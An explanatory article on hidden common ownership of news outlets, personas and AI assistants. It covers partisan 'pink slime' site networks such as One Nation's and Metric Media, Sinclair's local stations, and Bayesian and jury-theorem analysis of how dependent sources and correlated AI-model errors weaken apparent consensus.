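# Hidden common ownership of seemingly independent information sources in the age of AI

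## What is hidden common ownership of information sources?

Hidden common ownership of information sources exists when one operator (a person, company, campaign or state body) controls several sources that the audience thinks are separate, and outsiders cannot easily find the link. A source is anything an audience treats as a separate voice, such as a news outlet, an online persona or an AI assistant. The arrangement appeals to operators because a claim carries more weight when several separate voices make it.

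A case from the 2026 American midterm campaign has most of the important features of hidden common ownership. One Nation, a nonprofit that works with the Senate Republicans' main campaign fund, ran at least six websites styled as state news outlets. *Senate Republicans launch network of fake news sites*, an investigation by Judd Legum in Popular Information, lists them. One Nation billed the Alaska Navigator as "independent news covering the Last Frontier" and New Hampshire Daily as "an independent news organization". Ohio Pulse was "your trusted source for local news", Peach State Post was "Georgia's Premier News Source", and Maine Policy Updates was "Maine's News Source". Iowa Voice's slogan was "Stay Informed. Stay Iowa".

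The articles favored One Nation's candidates. An unsigned piece in the Alaska Navigator credited Senator Dan Sullivan, who was in a close race, with leading the fight against fentanyl trafficking. Its only evidence was his vote for a bill that 84 senators supported. An Iowa Voice story had a headline about what Iowa farmers say about the estate tax, but it quoted no farmers.

One Nation disclosed that it owned the Alaska Navigator, but only in small, faint type at the very bottom of the site. Most readers probably arrived through advertisements. One Nation spent between $198,900 and $274,640 promoting the six sites on platforms owned by Meta, Facebook's parent company. The Alaska Navigator ad that Popular Information examined correctly named One Nation as the payer but didn't say that it also owned the outlet. A voter who noticed the payer's name could reasonably conclude that an advocacy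 group had found a favourable article in an independent local paper and paid to promote it.

The Alaska Navigator is an example of a front outlet, a site that poses as an independent publication but serves an undisclosed or barely disclosed operator. Journalists call networks of such sites "pink slime" when they pose as local news. These networks predate current AI; one of them, Metric Media, had nearly 1,300 sites. Both major American parties have used such networks.

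The six One Nation sites each covered a different state, so few readers can have seen two of them and taken them for independent sources. Instead, One Nation made each site appear to confirm One Nation's own advertising, so that one organisation looked like two sources. In Georgia, a One Nation television ad accused Senator Jon Ossoff of opposing a larger child tax credit, and the Peach State Post site published an article with the same accusation, which Popular Information calls false.

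In a similar case in North Carolina, *Senate GOP’s fake news website falsely links Democrat to murder* (Legum, 2026) traced a site called The North Carolinian to the Senate Leadership Fund, the campaign fund that One Nation works with. An article on the site linked a murder to prison releases under the state's former governor, Roy Cooper, without mentioning that both the murder and the suspect's criminal record were in South Carolina. The fund then bought Meta ads for the article and ran a television ad on the same theme.

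False consensus is agreement among sources that traces back to one origin. (In psychology, the "false consensus effect" is instead people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their views.) Genuine consensus depends on source independence, which has a more exact meaning than "having different owners". Two sources are independent about a claim if, given whether the claim is true, one source's report gives no information about the other's. Two strangers who both saw a fire will both report it, but their reports match only because the fire happened.

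### Ownership, control, coordination and dependence

Writers on the subject often conflate four of the ways sources can fail to be independent: legal ownership, common control, coordination, and dependence on the same material. Each can occur alone, but One Nation's sites combine at least three of them.

Legal ownership is title to the company or the site. An index fund may hold shares in two rival newspaper groups and have no say in what either prints, so their papers can share an owner and still be as independent as any others. The owner named on a company register may be another company or a lawyer. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls the business.

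Common control is the power to decide what several sources say, whether or not one owns them. A ministry that tells the editors of privately owned newspapers what to print controls those papers without owning them. Control directly destroys independence, and ownership matters mostly because it usually brings control. The phrase "hidden common ownership" is therefore a little loose, as it also covers an operator who holds no shares. Evidence of control often emerges before evidence of ownership. Axios' *Democrats' swing-state local news ploy* (2022) tied at least 51 local-looking sites to writers for a single Washington media operation run by Democratic operatives. Shared writers are a good sign of common control, though they do not establish who owns each site.

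Coordination is agreement between actors who remain separate and could each refuse. In August 2018, hundreds of American newspapers accepted the Boston Globe's invitation to publish editorials defending the press at the same time. They had different owners, and each paper could write its own text or decline. In practice, it is hard to tell where coordination ends and common control begins. One Nation and the Senate Leadership Fund are distinct legal bodies, but One Nation gave the fund more than $70 million in the 2026 election cycle, and Legum treats The North Carolinian as part of the same network as One Nation's six sites. Whether they are one operator or two cooperating ones depends on who decides what the sites publish, and shared aims and large transfers of money are not enough to establish who does.

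Sources can depend on the same material without any contact between them. Peach State Post printed the full text of a story by 11Alive, an Atlanta news outlet, apparently without asking. 11Alive did not own, control or cooperate with the site, but the two outlets still counted as only one source for that story. The same is true of newspapers that print the same wire-agency report, and of two editors who ask the same AI model to summarise a court ruling and both publish its mistake. Such dependence need not be dishonest. Legum's investigation also ran on the States Newsroom website under another headline, *Dark money group backing Senate Republicans launches network of fake news sites* (2026), with a line crediting Popular Information, so a reader who found both versions could tell that they were the same investigation.

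### Degrees of concealment

Operators differ considerably in how much they hide. Courier, a Democratic-aligned network expanding to 20 state outlets, is among the more open. Its founder, Tara McGowan, announces its expansion to the press and hopes to reach all fifty states. *Dem 'Fake News' Op Expands to 9 More States Ahead of Midterms*, a hostile article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, describes the outlets as styled to resemble independent local ones. That may be true, and a casual reader of one outlet may never learn of the others, but anyone who wonders who runs Courier can easily find out.

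In the next case, the operator discloses its ownership where few readers will look, as with One Nation's faint footer. The National Republican Congressional Committee did something similar before an earlier midterm election, when it put up about two dozen sites with names like "Central Valley Update" and a box at the bottom of the page naming the committee as payer. In Time's *Republican Group Rolls Out Fake News Websites*, a spokesperson defended the sites as "a new and effective way to disseminate information" to voters. The defence has some merit, since the notice was there and partisan argument is legitimate, but it does not explain why a well-known committee would want its argument to look like local news.

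Lincoln Media, a project of a conservative California donor group called the Lincoln Club, put its notice in a less prominent place. The Markup's *Could this mysterious California news site influence the 2026 election?* (2026) reports that researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which tracks disinformation, found Lincoln Media's name deep in the privacy policies of sites such as The Angeleno and the Keystone Courier (unrelated to McGowan's Courier). The Markup's *It was John Wayne's political club* (2026) reports that the sites' stories go out over social media to what a video about the strategy calls the most influential two percent of voters.

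Some notices disclose that a publication's funders have a cause but don't name them. For example, Columbia Journalism Review's *Disinformation Weekly* quotes a disclaimer from a chain of conservative papers in Illinois, which said that part of their funding came from "advocacy groups who share our beliefs in limited government".

Beyond that point, the operator discloses nothing useful and uses shell companies or uninformative addresses, or stays anonymous. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Ohio midterms prove “pink slime” news is bipartisan* (2026), researchers at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism counted more than sixty sites that looked like Ohio local news and belonged to partisan networks. Two of them covered the same attack ad in the race for governor from opposite sides. The Buckeye Bulletin paid to promote the ad, and the Los Angeles Times connected the site to the Lincoln Media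 Foundation only afterwards. TiffinOhio.net, which reported the backlash, is one of six sites of NorthStar Civic Media, whose registered address is a Chicago apartment. Democratic groups spent more than a million dollars on Facebook ads for TiffinOhio's stories.

This kind of anonymity often means investigators can identify only a probable owner. Tow Center researchers combined ad records, page metadata and an advertising agency's client portal, but wrote in Columbia Journalism Review only that their evidence "appears to show close ties" between a site called the Morning Mirror and Forward Majority, a liberal group.

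In the most extreme cases, the operator supplies false information, such as an invented owner, a nonexistent reporter or a made-up history. The Alaska Navigator is a minor example. Its domain name dates from 20 March 2026, but the site carried an article dated January. Popular Information found in the source code that the article came from FakerPress, a tool for generating dummy content. The false date made the outlet look more established than it was. TiffinOhio is a less certain case. Tow Center researchers could not verify the identities of its four staff reporters, which is suspicious but doesn't show that anyone made them up.

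The Alaska Navigator also shows that one site can combine several degrees of concealment. It discloses its owner, though barely, and gives a false age. The people who ultimately pay for it are unknown, and One Nation broke no rule by withholding their names. Popular Information explains in an article on one of the group's television ads that One Nation does not have to disclose its donors, whereas the Senate Leadership Fund must report its own to the Federal Election Commission. The word "independent" in the site's description is arguably the worst falsehood. Hardly any reader of a news site would take it to mean formally independent of any candidate, though One Nation might defend the word on that ground.

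### Neighbouring practices

Openly concentrated media ownership can leave the public with fewer independent voices than any front network does. A company that owns a hundred newspapers and prints its name in all of them may run the same editorial in every one. Critics have good reasons to object, but the company hasn't deceived anyone about who is speaking. The distinction between open and hidden ownership is less clear when a company buys a publication and keeps quiet about it to preserve the publication's reputation, as large food companies have done with small organic brands. Buyers of those brands are mistaken about who made the product, even though every statement on the packet may be true.

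Astroturfing is hiding the sponsor of a message so that it looks like spontaneous public support. The deception is about where the message came from, so its facts may be right and many people may sincerely hold the opinion it expresses. Astroturfing can involve just one fake citizens' group, but an operator who invents hundreds of citizens is also hiding the common ownership of many sources. Social media platforms police some of these practices as coordinated inauthentic behavior, meaning groups of accounts or pages that work together while misleading people about who is behind them. Meta forbids such behavior, but the term does not clearly cover front outlets. The Markup judged it unclear whether Lincoln Media's sites would violate the ban.

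Impersonating a real outlet means publishing under its name or copying its design. This misleads readers about who the publisher is, and it also harms the newsroom whose reputation the impostor uses. A single fake page is enough to count as impersonation. Peach State Post presented 11Alive's article as its own work, which is closer to plagiarism. One Nation's sites generally imitated the look of local news, not a particular outlet.

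Anonymous publishing need not deceive readers, but it does when a writer uses a second name to agree with the first. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay did the reverse when they argued for the American constitution under the single name Publius, presenting three men as one voice. When a writer openly withholds a name, perhaps for fear of an employer or a government, readers know it is missing and can discount the argument accordingly.

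### Outlets, personas and assistants

The information sources covered here are outlets, personas and AI assistants. An outlet is a publication, with or without a newsroom behind it. A persona is an invented identity, such as an account, a byline or an expert, that an operator presents as a real person. Operators can use personas as reporters at outlets or as members of the public on social media. An AI assistant is a source because people ask it questions and treat its replies as information, often comparing them with another assistant's. Two assistants with different names and owners can run on the same underlying model, the AI model that produces the answers. They then depend on the same material even if nobody controls both. Model fingerprinting is the attempt to detect this from outside, by using two services' answers to test whether they run on the same or a related model.

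AI mainly lowers the cost of making each source look different. Repeating a message across many sites was already cheap. Metric Media reached its nearly 1,300 sites before chatbots were in common use, and Columbia Journalism Review's *The non-profits and PACs that spent $14 million* reports that researchers used computational methods to uncover the extent of the network. Variety cost money because somebody had to write each article afresh, keep a persona's manner consistent for months, and give every site its own character. Operators who avoided that expense left duplicates for readers and investigators to find, as One Nation did when it pasted in 11Alive's story and reused the attack from its own television ad. Popular Information reported no use of AI on those sites, and they could have been made without it. A language model can now turn the same claim into a farmer's complaint, a dry policy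 brief and an indignant editorial for very little money, so operators who run whole networks with AI have less need to reuse text. More varied prose does not make the domain registrations, advertising accounts and payments behind the sites any more varied.

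## Why does it matter whether sources are independent?

Agreement among sources is evidence for a claim because sources agree on it more often when it is true than when it is false. Independent sources agree on a false claim only if they all happen to make the same mistake, which is unlikely. But if one source makes a mistake and the others repeat it, they will all agree on the false claim. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, lets us calculate how much this difference matters.

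The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The odds after seeing some evidence are the odds before seeing it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

### Five sources or one

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a governor took a bribe. Each of five news sites would report the bribe with probability 0.8 if it happened and 0.2 if it didn't. A report from one site has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so it raises the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

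Now all five sites assert it. If they are independent, their probabilities multiply:

- If the claim is true: 0.8⁵ = 0.32768
- If it is false: 0.2⁵ = 0.00032
- Likelihood ratio: 0.32768 / 0.00032 = 1,024
- New odds: 1,024 to 9, or about 99%

If the five sites are copies of one source, they all assert the claim whenever that source does. The probability of seeing all five reports is then 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The ratio is 4 again, so four of the five sites add no evidence, and the reader should put the probability that the claim is true at only 31%.

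A reader who doesn't know which situation holds has to average over both. With a 20% chance that one source is behind all five sites, the sum is:

- If the claim is true: 0.8 × 0.32768 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.4221
- If it is false: 0.8 × 0.00032 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0403
- Likelihood ratio: about 10.5
- New odds: 10.5 to 9, or about 54%

This still assumes that the hidden source is four times likelier to assert the claim if it is true. An operator campaigning against the governor might assert it either way, in which case the hidden source's 0.8 and 0.2 both become 1:

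- If the claim is true: 0.8 × 0.32768 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4621
- If it is false: 0.8 × 0.00032 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2003
- Likelihood ratio: about 2.3
- New odds: 2.3 to 9, or about 20%

A single site under the same suspicion would also have taken the reader to about 20%, so the other four are worthless here too.

A modest suspicion that one operator runs all the sites weakens the evidence this much because the suspicion should grow with each matching report. Five independent sites would all assert a true claim only about one time in three, and would almost never all assert a false one, whereas one operator's sites always match, so unanimity is evidence of a single operator. After five matching reports, the chance that one source is behind them rises from 20% to 66%, or to 88% if the operator would assert the claim whether or not it was true.

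Past a certain point, extra matching reports make the claim less believable. If the hidden source does respond to the truth, the probability that the claim is true is 58% after three matching reports, 54% after five, 41% after ten and 32% after twenty. Some disagreement raises the probability. It is 88% if four sites assert the claim and a fifth declines to, because in this simple model the sites then can't be copies. That gives an operator a reason to stage disagreements among its own sites, and once readers expect staged disagreements, real ones reassure them less.

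### The effective number of sources

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, express the loss in another way: a set of dependent sources is worth some smaller number of independent ones. When every pair of sources is equally correlated, that effective number is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of sources and r is the correlation between the errors of any two, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The formula comes from asking how precise an average is. If each source's estimate has error variance v, the average of n such estimates has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. An average of m independent estimates has variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number.

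| Correlation r | 5 sources | 20 sources | 100 sources | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

At a correlation of 0.5, a network of 1,300 sites, about the size of Metric Media's, would be worth just under two independent sources.

The formula assumes that all sources are equally accurate and all pairs equally correlated. That isn't true of a mix of ten sites run by one operator and ten separately run newspapers, and an average correlation doesn't show the difference between the two groups. The formula also doesn't account for a constant slant. If every source exaggerates by the same amount every time, their errors don't vary together, so r can be zero while all of them are wrong in the same direction.

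### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classic argument for trusting many voices in 1785. His jury theorem applies to a group that settles a yes-or-no question by majority vote. If the members are right or wrong independently of one another, and each has the same probability above one half of being right, then the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (through odd numbers, to avoid ties), approaching certainty. For example, if five independent sources are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. With 25 such sources, the figure is above 99.9%.

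If one source is right 80% of the time, twenty-five copies of it are also right 80% of the time. If there is a 20% chance that all the sources are copies of one source, the majority's accuracy cannot exceed 96%, however many sources there are.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that voters who never influence one another can still fail to be independent, because they share evidence, concepts and methods that tend to make them right together and wrong together. If a thousand jurors hear the same convincing liar, for example, most will reach the wrong verdict. In a more realistic version of the theorem, larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at roughly the probability that the shared evidence points towards the truth.

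Correlation can even make a majority less accurate than a single member. Imagine three jurors who are each right 60% of the time. In 40% of cases all three are right, and in the other 60% only one is, with each juror being the correct one equally often. The majority is then right only 40% of the time. Yet the correlation between any two jurors is just 0.17, which the formula above converts to 2.25 independent votes, so a low correlation doesn't guarantee that a majority is more accurate than one juror.

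*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how independent the errors of nine AI models from seven companies were. The models judged how pairs of sentences were logically related, such as whether one followed from the other. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% for nine independent voters of the same ability. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent voters who all agreed would almost never be wrong.

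Human annotators also disagreed on some of Kohli's items, so an "error" shared by several models on those items may be a defensible reading. Kohli accounted for this by comparing items of similar difficulty, but difficulty explained only 7% of the shortfall, or about 14% with finer groupings.

### Owners and errors

Kohli's models come from seven different makers, so separate ownership doesn't guarantee independent errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of 21 AI judges to check e-commerce data, found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Even with the lower correlation across families, the whole panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

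The same thing happens with human publishers. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, cite a 2018 study of 45 blogs that deny climate science, 80% of which relied on a single site called Polar Bear Science. The bloggers needed no common owner for their agreement to be worth little more than that site's word. (Experiments on whether people notice this kind of dependence have had mixed results.)

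Conversely, two newsrooms with one owner can be independent about a particular claim. If each sends its own reporter to a trial and the owner has no interest in the verdict, their matching accounts count as two sources. If the trial is about the owner's taxes, they probably don't. Because independence can vary from claim to claim, the 20% in the worked example could equally be a reader's estimate of the chance that the owner intervened in the story. Hidden ownership prevents readers from making that estimate, because they don't know there is a common owner.

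### What a second report adds

Philosophers and psychologists have studied how a rational person should treat testimony from people who share information. *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning* (Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum, 2018) describes a puzzle about two urns. One holds five red balls for every blue ball, and the other holds five blue balls for every red ball. An experimenter secretly tips one urn into a bag. Three informants all say it was the mostly red urn, but a participant then draws a blue ball from the bag. How confident should the participant be that the informants are right?

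If each informant drew a ball in a separate room, the evidence is three red balls against one blue, and the probability of the red urn is 96%. If all three looked at the same ball, the evidence is one red ball against one blue, and the probability is 50%. Now suppose each drew a separate ball but heard the earlier answers, and that informants always name the likelier urn and trust their own ball in a tie. After hearing "red" twice, the third informant will say "red" even while holding a blue ball, so the third answer carries no information. That leaves two red balls against one blue, and the probability is 83%. An editor who runs a story because two respected rivals already have is in the third informant's position, even if nobody is hiding anything.

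It also matters what the informants pass on. If each one whispers the colours of the balls to the next, the last informant's report contains evidence from three balls. But evidence doesn't build up along the chain if they whisper only their conclusions, and the last report is then worth about as much as seeing one ball. Similarly, a newspaper that publishes its documents gives later reporters more to work with than one that publishes only its conclusion.

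A relayed report can add evidence, but only if the relayer checked the story and might have dropped it as a result. Suppose a second site calls the witness before repeating the bribery story, and this check would let through 90% of true stories but only 30% of false ones. Its report then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds that the story is true from 4:9 to 12:9, a probability of 57%. If the site had simply copied the story, the probability would have stayed at 31%.

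Even an unchecked copy is some evidence when the reader isn't sure what the original said. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives an example in which two friends each predict a storm. The listener first thinks a storm is 50% likely, and the first friend's report raises that to 68%. The second friend's report raises it to 82% if the friends saw separate forecasts, and to 76% if they saw the same one. A second report of the same forecast makes it more likely that the forecast did predict a storm. But the forecast is right only 80% of the time, so the listener's estimate can't pass 80% however many friends relay it. Copies add little in this way on the web, where a reader can usually open the original.

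### Can one source be better than two?

One well-known result seems to count against the value of independence. In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann compared two positive reports from a single source with one positive report from each of two independent sources. In their model, a source is either perfectly reliable, with probability r, or answers at random, saying yes with probability a. The two reports from a single source give stronger support whenever (1 − a)(1 − r) is more than one half.

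Two yeses from one source can support a claim more than two yeses from independent sources, because consistent answers can be evidence that the source is reliable. Suppose a claim has a 10% prior, each source has a 20% chance of being reliable (r = 0.2), and an unreliable source says yes at random 20% of the time (a = 0.2). An unreliable source would rarely say yes twice, so two yeses from the same source suggest that it is reliable and raise the claim's probability to 45%. Two yeses from independent sources raise it only to 36%.

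A propagandist, however, doesn't answer at random. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, modelled unreliable sources as biased, so that each gives the same answer every time, whatever the facts. With the same numbers, a second yes from the same source leaves the claim's probability at 20%, while a yes from each of two independent sources still raises it to 36%. Claveau's model better describes a front outlet on the subjects its operator cares about.

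However, *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* (Landes, 2020) describes another model in which one source sometimes supports a claim better than two. In this model, unreliable sources lean towards yes, as sponsored research might, and even reliable ones make mistakes. Claveau also found cases in which making two partly dependent sources somewhat more independent weakened their support, though Landes traces these to an inconsistent way of measuring partial independence.

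None of these exceptions applies when an operator hides common ownership, because they all involve a person who knows that both reports came from one source and can judge its consistency accordingly. Someone who mistakes one biased source for two will give the claim a 36% probability when the evidence supports only 20%.

*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2023) looks for the best strategy for readers who have no idea how their sources are related, judging each strategy by its result under the worst possible correlation. When there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions, such as voting for or against a governor who is either guilty or innocent, one optimal strategy is to rely on a single source and ignore the rest. More complicated decisions can justify using several sources, up to a limit that depends on the decision.

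That is a very cautious policy, and it wastes a lot of good evidence when the sources are independent. It also assumes the reader knows how reliable each source is on its own, which is unlikely if an operator secretly controls the source.

### Harms other than false belief

Hidden common ownership can do damage even when everything the sources publish is true. Readers use the press and social media to learn what other people think, as well as what has happened. If one operator's twenty sites all complain about an estate tax, a reader may learn the correct tax rate but overestimate how many people are angry about it. A legislator might change a vote because of this mistake, and people who disagree with the complaints might keep quiet because they think they are outnumbered. The Iowa Voice headline about what farmers say could mislead readers in this way, because the story under it quoted no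 farmers.

Rival outlets also correct each other. If each of five independent newsrooms has a 30% chance of catching a given error, the chance that at least one catches it is 83%. If one operator runs all five and makes every decision centrally, the chance is only 30%, and it may be close to zero if the error is deliberate. People also often doubt a scandal that no outlet has reported, which is sensible when the outlets compete but a mistake when one operator can silence them all. If the common ownership is hidden, readers have no obvious reason to look for other sources.

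Suspicion of hidden common ownership also harms honest outlets. In the worked example, reports from five independent sites raise readers' confidence in a claim from 10% to 99%. If readers come to think there is even a 1% chance that such a group belongs to an operator who would publish the claim whether or not it was true, the same five reports raise their confidence only to 78%. The five sites then need more evidence to convince the same readers, even if they have done nothing wrong.

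## What did owners of many outlets do before AI?

It is hard to tell from outside whether an owner influences what an outlet publishes. A station with a conservative owner may have conservative coverage because its audience is conservative. The most useful evidence comes from outlets that change owners while their audience stays the same.

### Sinclair's local stations

By late 2017 Sinclair Broadcast Group owned 193 local television stations in 89 American markets. It had bought 14 of them, ten with their own news programmes, from Bonten Media Group on 1 September that year. The political scientists Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain treated the purchase as a natural experiment. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Media Consolidation Means Less Local News, More Right Wing Slant*, Martin says they wanted to find out whether stations give audiences what they want or owners impose their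 own views.

The researchers gathered transcripts from 743 stations, nearly every station with a local news programme, and cut them into 7.4 million segments of two and a half minutes. A topic model, which groups texts by the words that tend to occur together, estimated how much of each segment was about local politics, national politics or something else. To measure slant, the researchers compared the stations' phrases with those that Republicans and Democrats use in Congress. They then subtracted the change in coverage at other stations in the same markets from the change at the former Bonten stations after the sale. This removes the effect of anything that affected every newsroom at once, such as a busy month in national politics.

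After the Bonten stations were sold, the share of their coverage given to national politics rose by about three percentage points, or a quarter of the average level. The increase is equivalent to a little under a minute of a half-hour programme. The share given to local politics fell by about half as much. The stations had leaned slightly left before the sale, and their national coverage then moved right by roughly one standard deviation of the differences among local stations. The same shift would be small in Congress, because politicians differ from each other far more than local stations do.

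Viewers don't seem to have wanted the change. The acquired stations lost about 600 households per programme, compared with a typical audience of 25,000. That loss is too small to distinguish from zero, but the data rule out a gain of more than about 700. Stations that Sinclair had owned for longer drew about 7,000 fewer households than rivals in the same market. This comparison is weaker evidence because Sinclair may have bought stations that were already struggling.

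Politics may not have been Sinclair's only motive. Running one centrally made segment on every station costs less than having each station report on its own town council. Martin and McCrain found that Sinclair increased coverage of the Trump administration's scandals about as much as coverage of foreign policy, which would be surprising if its only aim were to help Republicans. It didn't increase crime coverage, which might have suited a conservative message but needs local reporters. Some of the shift from local to national news would therefore probably happen under any owner trying to save money across many stations. The motive makes little difference to how independent the stations are as sources, because a mistake in a centrally made segment reaches every station that airs it.

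The experiment covers one buyer, ten newsrooms and a few months. It is strong evidence about what Sinclair did but much weaker about owners in general.

Sinclair also sent its stations "must-run" segments, including commentaries by Boris Epshteyn, a former Trump White House official. In spring 2018 it had its local anchors read a script as if they were speaking for their own newsrooms. Reading from a template with blanks for their names and the local area, they warned viewers about false stories on social media and about outlets that repeat them without checking. Sinclair said the message had no political agenda. The sports site Deadspin edited the broadcasts into a single video, in which anchors from across the country say "This is extremely dangerous to our democracy" in chorus.

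Few viewers could have noticed that other stations were reading the same script, because most saw only their own station. Sinclair's ownership was on public record, but on air its stations showed the logo of a national network such as ABC or Fox and nothing that identified Sinclair, so the case is close to hidden common ownership.

Matthew Levendusky's *How Does Local TV News Change Viewers' Attitudes?* (2022) also found effects on opinion. People in areas with a Sinclair station approved less of President Obama while he was in office and were less likely to vote for the Democratic presidential candidate. Levendusky measured where people lived, and many presumably never watched the station, so the effect on regular viewers may be larger than the average effect.

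### The case for common owners

The best-known evidence against the importance of owners is a study of newspapers, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro's *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010). It developed the method that Martin and McCrain later adapted, which counts how often a paper uses phrases favored by congressional Republicans, such as "death tax," or by congressional Democrats, such as "estate tax." Readers' politics accounted for about 20% of the variation in slant among American daily papers, and the owner's identity for far less. After adjusting for location, the study found that two papers in the same chain were no more similar in slant than two papers with different owners.

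This is compatible with the Sinclair result. Most newspaper chains want to sell newspapers, and a chain that annoys its readers loses money. A few owners with strong political aims could behave differently without changing the industry average much. Word choice in political stories also can't show whether a paper ignored a scandal at its parent company.

Gentzkow and Shapiro's explanation depends on outlets needing to please their readers. The One Nation sites did not need to, because One Nation funded them and paid Meta to bring people to them. Readers' tastes influence such an outlet much less, so evidence about commercial newspapers is a poor guide to how it will behave.

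The economist Peter Steiner argued in 1952 that one owner might offer the public more variety than several competitors. Suppose a town has three radio stations and 1,000 listeners, of whom 700 want only comedy, 200 only news and 100 only opera. Three rival owners would all broadcast comedy, because a third of the comedy audience (about 233 people) is larger than the whole news audience. A single owner of all three stations would gain nothing by broadcasting comedy twice, so would offer one station of each kind and reach all 1,000 listeners.

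The result changes if listeners are less fussy. If opera lovers would put up with comedy, a single owner could keep them without paying for an opera station. Still, there is some evidence for Steiner's view. Steven Berry and Joel Waldfogel found that after the United States relaxed its limits on radio ownership in 1996, mergers increased the variety of formats relative to the number of stations.

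But stations can differ in format without being independent. The opera station will not correct the news station's mistakes, while a second news station with a different owner might. An owner who wants to persuade people also has a reason to vary the format, since a comedy station and a news station can carry the same political message to different audiences.

A more practical defence of common ownership is that it pays for journalism. Broadcasters told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American stations, that ownership limits prevented long-term investment in local news while streaming services took their advertising, according to The Desk's *FCC votes to end broadcast TV ownership cap* (2026). If a merger keeps a station from closing its newsroom, the town has one more news source than it would have had, even if that source is less independent than before.

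Owners may not spend the savings from mergers on their newsrooms. Nexstar, the largest American station owner, promised investors $300 million a year in savings from its purchase of its rival Tegna. Michigan Public's *Judge halts local TV giant Nexstar's takeover of rival Tegna until trial* (2026) notes that such savings have often come from layoffs, and that Nexstar merged the newsrooms of its Indianapolis stations after an earlier purchase. Nexstar says that the Tegna deal will support continued investment in local journalism. It could cut jobs and still invest in news by producing more hours with fewer reporters, but the extra hours would then add little independent evidence.

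### Pink slime before chatbots

Sinclair bought stations that already had audiences and reputations. Brian Timpone, a former television reporter, helped develop the cheaper method of creating outlets from nothing. His earlier company, Journatic, sold local stories to established newspapers. In 2012 the radio programme This American Life revealed that some of the stories had invented American bylines and that low-paid writers in the Philippines had worked on them. Ryan Smith, who had worked for Journatic, compared its product to "pink slime", the processed beef that producers add to mince. People later used the name for networks of imitation local papers.

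Metric Media became the largest of these networks. In December 2019 Priyanjana Bengani of the Tow Center counted at least 450 sites in a group of linked networks, 189 of them Metric Media sites. Over two weeks those 189 sites published more than 15,000 different stories, only about a hundred of which had a human reporter's byline. Most of the rest came from press releases or from software that put public data, such as fuel prices, into ready-made sentences. By October 2020 the network had grown to nearly 1,300 sites.

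Owners could use the same template to report petrol prices in every county that had data. The articles were dull and repetitive, but they gave each site new local headlines every day, which made it look more like a newspaper than if it had carried only five articles attacking a senator.

Clients requested some of the other stories. *As Local News Dies, a Pay-for-Play Network Rises in Its Place* (2020), by Davey Alba and Jack Nicas of the New York Times, describes one on the site Maine Business Daily that accused Sara Gideon, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, of hypocrisy. A freelance writer in New York State had earned $22 for it, and readers had no way of knowing that a Republican operative had requested it. Alba and Nicas found that Republican campaigns and conservative groups had paid Timpone's companies at least $1.7 million. Columbia Journalism Review later put spending by nonprofits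 and political action committees at $14 million.

Paid coverage makes it harder to say who controls a source. Timpone's network could publish articles for different clients, who may not have known each other. For a given claim, the relevant operator may be the client who ordered the story, while the network hides where it came from. Two sites in the network could even be independent of each other on claims ordered by unrelated clients, although a reader couldn't tell.

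Democratic-aligned groups built networks too. In 2022, Axios found 51 sites, with names like the Milwaukee Metro Times and the Mecklenburg Herald, that belonged to a company called Local Report. Writers at The American Independent, a Washington operation founded by the Democratic operative David Brock, supplied the sites with articles. As with Metric Media, the names suggested local newsrooms that did not exist.

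Courier Newsroom is a less clear example. Tara McGowan started it in 2019 while running Acronym, a nonprofit that did digital campaigning for Democrats. Its outlets have separate local names, such as Cardinal & Pine in North Carolina and UpNorthNews in Wisconsin, but they employ reporters who do original work under their own names. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2019 that Courier planned to use Facebook advertising to show its articles to selected voters in swing states. Courier may therefore show someone an accurate, well-reported article because it might change their vote.

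Few people seem to have visited such sites deliberately. Using web-browsing records, Ryan Moore and colleagues estimated in *The Consumption of Pink Slime Journalism* (2023) that roughly 4% of American adults visited at least one pink slime site around the 2020 election. In 2024 the ratings company NewsGuard counted 1,265 partisan sites posing as local news, slightly more than the 1,213 remaining US daily newspapers. These counts are a very poor measure of influence, because one city newspaper can have more readers than hundreds of template-filled sites.

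Browsing records miss part of the audience. People who scroll past a headline in a Facebook ad have still seen a claim with a newspaper's name on it. Others received the articles on paper. ProPublica reported in 2024 that newspapers called the Catholic Tribune, which had ties to Timpone's network, were arriving in mailboxes in five swing states. Some people must also have seen the claims in a campaign ad that cited a local "newspaper". A site therefore reached at least as many people as visited it, but how many more is unclear.

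### Station mergers and the national cap

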